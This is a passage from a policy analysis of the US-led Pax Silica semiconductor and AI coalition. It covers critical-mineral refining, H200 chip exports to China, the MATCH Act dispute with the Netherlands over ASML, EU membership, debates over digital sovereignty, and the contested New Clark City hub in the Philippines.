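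The coalition has addressed much of this criticism by adding members. India has joined, and so has the EU, as Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) reported. Only Canada and Taiwan from Bean's list have not joined. Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan, also new members, have minerals to sell.

The Atlantic Council's main concern was refining. It argued that agreements with mining countries achieve little if companies keep shipping the ore elsewhere for processing, and it proposed a fund to build refineries in those countries. The Pax Silica Fund could serve this purpose, since its stated aims include mineral processing, but it is unclear whether the fund has paid for any refinery yet.

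Bean's most useful proposal is for the US Defense Department to agree to buy a plant's gallium for 20 years, so that the owner could survive a period when Chinese producers sold below cost. The department made a similar commitment in July 2025, when it guaranteed the American rare-earth company MP Materials a minimum price for ten years. The Declaration does not commit members to such guarantees, although Helberg has talked about joint action on dumping. A guarantee would probably help a refinery more than another signatory would, but taxpayers would have to cover the difference whenever market prices fell below the guaranteed one.

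The critics also see a shortage of skilled workers. The Atlantic Council wants an agreement that would let clean-room engineers, power-plant operators and materials scientists move easily between member countries, with shared training and mutually recognized qualifications. Bean adds that Asian chipmakers will hesitate to invest in the United States while its immigration policy is unpredictable. The AI Opportunity Statement mentions skilled workers, but none of the five working groups that ten members proposed in November focuses mainly on them.

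The coalition also lacks common standards. An AI product that is legal in the United States may need changes before a company can sell it in a country with different rules. The Atlantic Council thinks the coalition could become a shared regulatory zone. The working group on policy frameworks might take this up, but its stated purpose is to favour innovation, which could mean fewer rules in each country rather than the same rules in all of them. For the Silicon Highway, the State Department has left applicants to propose their own technical standards for connecting to Panama's systems.

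Chile, Argentina, Kazakhstan and the Philippines were not among the ten governments that proposed the working groups. Unless the groups bring in other members, the coalition will discuss mineral supply without several of the countries it recruited as suppliers.

Another problem is that the Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program may exclude companies from other member countries. The program promotes "full-stack" packages, which combine the hardware, models and applications a foreign buyer needs. Some companies recommended letting trusted foreign suppliers join the consortia that offer these packages, but the Atlantic Council found that non-American firms appeared to be ineligible. A South Korean or Swedish company might be able to take part only as a supplier to an American firm, if at all.

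At the India summit in February 2026, Kratsios announced a National Champions Initiative to integrate partner countries' companies with the American stack. However, Commerce Department guidance published in March did not mention the initiative, according to the Atlantic Council. The working groups cannot decide by themselves whether these companies can take part, because the Commerce Department sets the programme's rules.

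Bean also doubts that partners trust Washington to remain committed. Mines, refineries and chip plants often take five to ten years of investment, and when Bean wrote, the administration had three years left. Unpredictable tariffs also make it harder for a company to estimate what a plant will earn. New signatories do not solve this problem, and a non-binding text gives investors little protection if a later president loses interest.

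### Selling chips to China

On 8 December 2025, four days before the coalition's launch, Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI processor, though not the company's best. Bean argued that this did not fit the stakes Washington had described at the summit. If the contest over AI is as serious as Helberg says, it is odd to sell China one of the main things it lacks.

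The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the conditions a month later in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). It would consider applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. Sellers had to show that the United States had enough supply, and a third party had to review the chips before export, according to NewsNation's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. Tom's Hardware reported that the chips would pass through American territory for inspection and incur a 25 per cent duty.

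The administration said these sales would strengthen national security. As Tom's Hardware reconstructed the reasoning, a total ban pushes China to develop its own chips faster, while limited access slows that down and leaves the United States ahead. This is a serious argument, because Chinese companies that can buy good American chips have less reason to buy from Huawei. But the same chips help them train better models now, and Beijing can keep subsidising its own chipmakers anyway. Much depends on how many chips Washington allows to be sold and how far they trail the best ones.

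Policy moved the other way in November 2026, when a new rule restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips that they had been renting over the internet from data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as closing a way around existing controls. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centres and chip exporters must check who ultimately owns or controls their customers. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had reached China, which, if roughly right, means the old controls had serious gaps.

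The rule also requires new licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil and Singapore, which the Commerce Department considers at higher risk of passing chips on. Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica, and the export office's announcement is dated 15 November, the day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration. The department has reason for suspicion, since American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, over possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. But the rule shows that membership in the coalition does not guarantee easier access to American technology.

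Legal H200 sales to China seem to have stopped. In August Nvidia told investors that its forecast assumed no revenue from data centre processors in China. In November it said it had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips there, according to Nexithon Technologies' *DeepSeek Closed a $15 Billion Round and Still Rations Tokens* (2026). American policy is therefore stricter in practice than the January rule suggests, although Washington could still approve sales later.

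None of this directly contradicts the coalition's aim of relying less on China, because a country can sell chips to China while buying fewer minerals from it. The greater difficulty is persuading allies to accept losses of their own. Senators have proposed forcing the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Those governments can fairly ask why their companies should give up Chinese customers if Nvidia may regain its own.

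The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described "mixed signals" from Washington in January, when the government reopened H200 sales while Congress was considering limits on remote access. Trump added to the confusion in November by suggesting that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on sales to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reported. Partners could reasonably conclude that American controls depend partly on the current state of relations with Beijing.

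### How to tell if it is working

The best way to tell whether supply chains have moved is to track how much gallium, rare earths and other critical minerals is refined outside China each year, and whether China's share of the total falls. The State Department plans to track outputs such as the number of shipments the Silicon Highway screens, but that number, like the number of signatories, is weak evidence of a shift in supply chains.

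Both figures will move slowly. Encouraging signs by the end of 2027 would be signed awards from the Pax Silica Fund, investors' money committed to named projects, long-term purchase contracts and refineries under construction. Without these, an announced investment target would be weak evidence of progress.

It will also be hard to tell which results the coalition caused. MP Materials got its price guarantee before Pax Silica existed, but any growth in its output will improve the same statistics used to judge the coalition. Stronger evidence would be a plant that needed several members, such as one in Chile with Gulf money and a Japanese buyer, whose investors said the coalition had brought them together.

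A new Chinese export restriction would be a harder test. If other suppliers kept members' factories running through a cut-off like the one in 2025, the coalition would have achieved much of what Helberg promised.

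## What membership costs the partners

Governments join Pax Silica partly to reduce their reliance on China, but many will then depend more on the United States for chips, AI models and investment. Whether they end up safer depends largely on how Washington treats countries that need its technology.

### Why governments join

The main attraction of membership is access to American chips. Before India and the EU joined, the Elcano Institute, a think tank in Madrid, argued that the coalition separates allies, who get priority if something disrupts supply, from clients, who can still buy chips, models and services on Washington's conditions. The Declaration does not promise members this priority. Governments also hope for investment from the coalition's richer members, and for a say in rules that will probably affect them whether they join or not.

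Washington left India out of the December 2025 launch of Pax Silica, and Indian opposition politicians attacked their government for missing out. The Elcano Institute attributed the omission to India's lack of cutting-edge capabilities at any critical stage of chipmaking. But in January the US ambassador, Sergio Gor, said India would be invited, and it signed in February, on the last day of its own AI summit. India's chip industry can't have changed much in ten weeks, so Washington probably cared more about winning a huge market for American AI.

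India needed compute. It has made progress on its own models and applications, but its processing power comes from Nvidia and Google chips, as Bhandari (2026) points out in *India Signs the Pax Silica*. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule would have made India apply for licences to buy advanced chips, while the Declaration came with no such requirement.

India's membership also came with no assurance that Washington would not withdraw the technology later. Bhandari thinks American diplomats should offer one, and expects India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States in the meantime. If India ever shuts Chinese companies out of its AI supply chains, Bhandari expects it to do so for its own reasons, as with Huawei's telecoms equipment. India did gain some say in the coalition as one of the ten members that proposed the working groups in November, a role most later members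 did not have.

### Europe signs

The European Commission presented its signature in June as a way to strengthen Europe's "tech sovereignty", arguing that cooperation would make silicon supply chains more secure and create opportunities for European business. It had just adopted a Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes a second Chips Act. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, noted that the package repeatedly rejects isolation and decoupling, but that most of its proposals aim at autonomy, control and industrial capacity. Europe can combine cooperation with greater autonomy by building some capacity of its own and buying the rest from partners.

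The European Parliament did not debate the decision to sign beforehand. Marco Perugini explains why in *Binding Without Debating* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). In early June COREPER, the committee of member states' ambassadors in Brussels, authorised the Commission to sign. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, Parliament must consent to international agreements in fields where it shares lawmaking power. These include chip policy, where Parliament co-legislated the European Chips Act of 2023. But Article 218 does not apply to non-binding declarations, and COREPER's papers classified this text as non-binding.

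Perugini accepts that the procedure was legally correct but objects that leaving Pax Silica could become difficult even though no law prevents it. Europeans might train at the Foundry School, a workforce programme designed with Stanford University, and its standards could become requirements in practice. Members might pay into the coalition's fund, and suppliers might treat a country that left as less reliable.

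Some of these predictions look shaky. The $250 million announced for the fund is American money, and the Declaration creates no secretariat, although Perugini writes of a "secretariat function". The worry will be more justified if the working groups start writing standards, especially since the EU was not among the members that proposed the groups. Perugini wants the Commission to publish an assessment of how the coalition is evolving and to consider voluntarily sending the matter to Parliament, both of which would take very little effort.

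The Elcano Institute was more concerned with bargaining power. No country can finance a whole AI supply chain alone, so members need joint investment and insurance, and the institute expects Washington to set the political, monetary and regulatory rules for both. It also argued that the United States finds a divided Europe easier to manage. Europe is already divided on industrial policy, since each of the EU's 27 members in effect runs its own. Germany, for example, offered Intel more than €10 billion for a factory that the company cancelled.

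The Europeans coordinated on joining, at least. The Dutch government waited so that it could move together with its European partners. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma signed in Washington on 23 June, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026), which removes most of the doubt about Dutch membership.

### ASML and the MATCH Act

Sjoerdsma had gone to Washington mainly to lobby against the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose the American rules directly on that country's toolmakers, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Washington already claims authority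 over many foreign products made with American technology, and ASML's machines contain American parts.

ASML has never shipped its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. The MATCH Act concerns deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that uses longer wavelengths. The Netherlands restricted exports of some of these in 2023. The bill would cover more of them and also stop ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers already own.

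The case for the bill is reasonable, since export controls work poorly if Dutch or Japanese companies can sell China what American ones cannot. American toolmakers also resent losing Chinese customers to foreign rivals. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, counters that tighter limits would make Chinese companies develop their own tools faster. The same disagreement exists over Nvidia's H200, but the bill would restrict foreign companies rather than an American one.

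*Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales this year. ASML could probably survive losing those sales, since demand for AI chips pushed its third-quarter sales to a record €11.7 billion. A servicing ban might do more damage elsewhere, because factories in China make many ordinary chips for foreign customers and their ASML machines need maintenance. Gore-Langton compares the risk to events in 2025, when China blocked exports of Nexperia chips and carmakers around the world ran short within weeks.

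The Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". The bill's supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress will probably take up in December. If the measure passes, the Dutch government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce it, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

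The MATCH Act would affect ASML even if the Netherlands had stayed out of Pax Silica, so it isn't really a consequence of membership. But the bill suggests that membership offers little protection. The Dutch cabinet had hoped that acting as a reliable partner would persuade Congress that the existing restrictions were enough. Five months later the bill had more support in Washington, though Stanciuc attributes this to a separate controversy around Nvidia.

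Joining does not seem to have required the Dutch to make concessions on other issues. A few weeks before signing, the government blocked an American takeover of Solvinity, the company that runs the login system for Dutch public services, because it feared that data held in the Netherlands could fall under US law. Sjoerdsma said the US ambassador's reported concerns about that decision did not come up in Washington.

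### Helberg's "digital sovereignty trap"

Helberg thinks many governments are responding to dependence in the wrong way. In his June 2026 essay, *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, he rejects the idea that every country should own its computers, data and models, which he associates with the United Nations. He argues that if forty governments each fund a national AI champion, the forty companies will sell much the same product in markets too small to support even one, and their profits will disappear while American companies invent the next generation. He says countries should instead contribute what they do best and build on shared technology.

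His example is 5G. The United States had no national champion making the radio equipment, so American companies bought it from allies and concentrated on the cloud services and software that run over the networks.

Helberg is right about the waste, because a frontier model costs a great deal to train and can be out of date within a year. Kilcoyne writes in *The sane insanity of digital sovereignty* that some supporters of a "EuroStack" want the Commission to spend €300 billion on European cloud and AI infrastructure. Internet Policy Review's *The internet is breaking up* argues that a complete national stack of internet infrastructure suits an authoritarian state with enormous funds and decades of isolation behind it, and that even Russia has struggled to copy China's model.

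Helberg's argument is weak because he judges national AI systems as businesses, while governments often want them as insurance. A backup model has to keep hospitals and ministries running if a foreign supplier cuts them off, which it can do without making a profit or matching the best American model. Helberg accepts this reasoning for minerals. He wants governments to protect new gallium refineries outside China because relying on one supplier is dangerous, even though these refineries also duplicate existing capacity, usually at a higher cost.

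He would presumably reply that the United States, unlike China, is a partner countries can trust. His case would then depend much more on American reliability than on the economics of copying. That was a hard case to make in June 2026, because Washington had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. *The AI Sovereignty Problem, from Brussels to Bengaluru* (Hendrix, 2026) noted that a fictional scenario called Europe 2031 had imagined such an order coming in 2029. The Elcano Institute had expected big technology companies to make cut-offs less likely, since they would not want to lose markets, but Anthropic's commercial interest did not prevent this one.

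Data raises a similar problem. In June 2025 the French Senate asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. Under oath, he said no, according to an account quoted by the House of Lords Library.

The 5G example is also of limited help. Washington had kept Huawei out for security reasons, but American carriers could still choose between Ericsson and Nokia, which are based in different countries. A government that wants a frontier model and won't buy Chinese has to choose among companies that are nearly all under US jurisdiction.

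Many advocates of digital sovereignty want less than a full national stack. *Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty* (Ballesteros, Laux and Lundblad, 2026) defines technological sovereignty as the ability to make meaningful choices about technology without getting locked in, and it rejects isolation. Helberg's essay has no good argument against a country buying American AI while writing its software to work with several models and keeping a spare model that it can download and run on its own computers.

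### The hub at New Clark City

The Philippines is making a more visible commitment than most members. In April 2026, it and the United States announced a 4,000-acre (about 1,600-hectare) industrial hub at New Clark City, which is partly on the site of a former American air base. The United States left the base in 1991. In RFA's *Proposed US-led tech hub in the Philippines will secure supply chains* (2026), Chester Cabalza, who founded a think tank in Manila, welcomed the hub as a reversal of that retreat.

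The hub would produce inputs for semiconductors and AI and process critical minerals. The Philippines already assembles, tests and packages chips, which is the less profitable end of the industry. Joshua Bingcang, who has run the state agency in charge, the Bases Conversion and Development Authority (BCDA), wants the hub to move the country into more valuable work. The government expects up to $70 billion in investment and up to 200,000 jobs, according to *Trump's Philippines Visit Sparks Protests Over US-led Pax Silica Project* (Le, 2026).

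Those numbers are uncertain. In June an official put the likely investment at $10 billion (Constantin, 2026, *US-Philippines AI hub could draw $10bn, with a 99-year lease*). In August officials told a Senate hearing that foreign investors had not yet submitted a development plan (Newsbytes.PH, 2026, *Pax Silica plans still unclear as BCDA admits lack of local consultation*). Without a plan, nobody can say with much confidence how many people the hub will employ.

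### Whose law?

The argument about sovereignty began in May, after the Wall Street Journal reported that the hub would operate under American jurisdiction. On 18 May, when Helberg visited the site to unveil a marker, Bingcang told reporters that Washington had asked for diplomatic immunity for Americans at the hub. "That's their request, but we did not agree to that," he said, according to GMA Network. He promised that the hub would be a regular business development contract with no special arrangement for the United States.

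Bingcang said two Philippine laws, the Investors' Lease Act and the BCDA's charter, would govern the hub, and that the Justice Department had approved this framework, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *PH rejects US bid for diplomatic immunity, American law coverage*. Helberg declined to discuss the US request that day. He said the two governments had two years to negotiate terms, according to Manila Bulletin's *US wants American law to govern new Philippine AI hub* (2026).

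A week later Helberg denied on X that the United States had sought diplomatic immunity. He said people had taken his earlier remarks out of context, and that Washington wanted legal certainty and predictability for investors. The State Department did not directly explain why his account differed from the Philippine one.

Bingcang's account of the request seems more likely to be right, because he described it specifically and on the record, and had little to gain from inventing it during Helberg's visit. The two men may also have meant different things by "immunity". Manila Bulletin's *PCCI backs rejection of US immunity* (2026) described the American proposal as "diplomatic property status" for the hub, which could protect the site without exempting everyone who worked there from prosecution. The country's largest business group supported the government's refusal, even though it would presumably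 welcome the investment.

Constantin reported that officials were considering leasing the site to Washington for 99 years. Bingcang has since said the BCDA will keep ownership and foreign and private investors will get only long-term leases. Who signs the lease may matter more than its length, because a foreign government, unlike an ordinary company, can sometimes claim immunity from lawsuits.

### Land, water, minerals and war

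The most immediate objection comes from people who live on the land, including members of the Aeta, an Indigenous people, who say the BCDA is already pressing them to leave. Kalikasan, an environmental network, estimates that the hub could displace thousands of Indigenous people and farmers. Bingcang replies that the hub will displace no Indigenous communities and that the site is public land, which a 1992 law set aside for industry. But public ownership does not settle ancestral claims, and Antonio Tinio, a member of the House of Representatives, told Le that Indigenous residents have one pending in the area. Le also saw a letter in which the BCDA told a resident that the New Clark City project would affect the land they occupied. Officials admitted in August that they had not finished consulting the affected communities.

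The BCDA expects a fully developed hub to use 65 to 90 million litres of water a day, about as much as 600,000 households, and up to 3 gigawatts of electricity. It plans to collect surplus water from local waterways, treat it and recycle it. It has also awarded a Saudi company a contract for 500 megawatts of solar power and has discussed a gas plant. At full output the solar farm would supply a sixth of the hub's maximum demand, and at night it would supply nothing. The hub would therefore probably also need gas power or electricity from a grid that other Filipinos need too.

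CEC Philippines' *Pax Silica and the Cost of “Progress”* (2026), a policy brief from an environmental group, argues that much of the damage would occur beyond the site itself. Demand from the hub could encourage more mining elsewhere in the country, and chip factories produce chemically contaminated wastewater. The group fears that the Philippines will go on supplying raw materials while foreign companies keep most of the profit. Critics quoted by Beltran (2026), in *Philippines’ Pax Silica AI hub plan slammed for mineral ‘plunder’*, call the plan plunder. The government responds that processing and manufacturing at home would let the country keep more of the value. That could happen, but it depends on what investors build and whom they hire.

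Some activists also fear that the hub could become a target in a war between the United States and China. Arnold Padilla of the International League of Peoples' Struggle told Bulatlat (2026) that it would serve American industrial and military needs. The risk is real but hard to estimate, because nobody knows yet what the factories will make. American forces can already use several Philippine bases, so the hub would add to an existing danger.

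In November thousands of students, activists and Indigenous people protested in the days before Trump arrived in Manila for a regional summit. On 15 November police blocked a march towards the venue. *Protesters Arrested Amid Tensions at ASEAN Summit in Manila* (Apacible, 2026) reported nine arrests at one march. *Why Donald Trump’s AI Pax Silica Project Prompted Protests in Philippines* (Giella) reported more than 300 that day in Manila and nearby Muntinlupa. *Police Brutality and Mass Arrests Ensue as ASEAN Summit Convenes in Manila*, by ICHRP, a human rights group that supports the protesters, put the day's total at over 330.

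Amnesty International accused the police of widespread violations of the right to protest and called for the immediate release of those arrested. The national police chief said he had told officers to show "maximum tolerance" and that the police were not there to suppress legitimate concerns. The crowds were also protesting against Trump and the war in Iran, so their size is a poor measure of opposition to the hub.

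### What to watch

For the Philippines, the final contract will matter more than anything either side said in May. It should show who holds the lease, which courts hear disputes, and whether Philippine police, tax and labour inspectors can enter the site as they would any other. If it matches Bingcang's promises, the sovereignty objection will be much weaker, though the objections about land and water will remain. Bingcang is leaving the BCDA, so someone else may have to keep those promises. *Senate committee of the whole set to tackle Pax Silica project* (Clores, 2026) reported that the Senate formed itself into a committee of the whole in September to examine the project, and it can use that committee to press for the terms in public.

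It is not yet clear whether the other members can refuse Washington on export controls or AI rules and still get American technology. A few have refused on smaller matters. The Philippines turned down immunity, and Kazakhstan was still in China's WAICO in late October despite American pressure. If the EU enforced its AI law against American companies and European firms could still buy the best chips, that would suggest members can refuse on larger matters too. The MATCH Act may test this sooner and more severely. If Congress passes it and the Dutch refuse to go along, Washington could cut ASML off from the American parts used in its machines.
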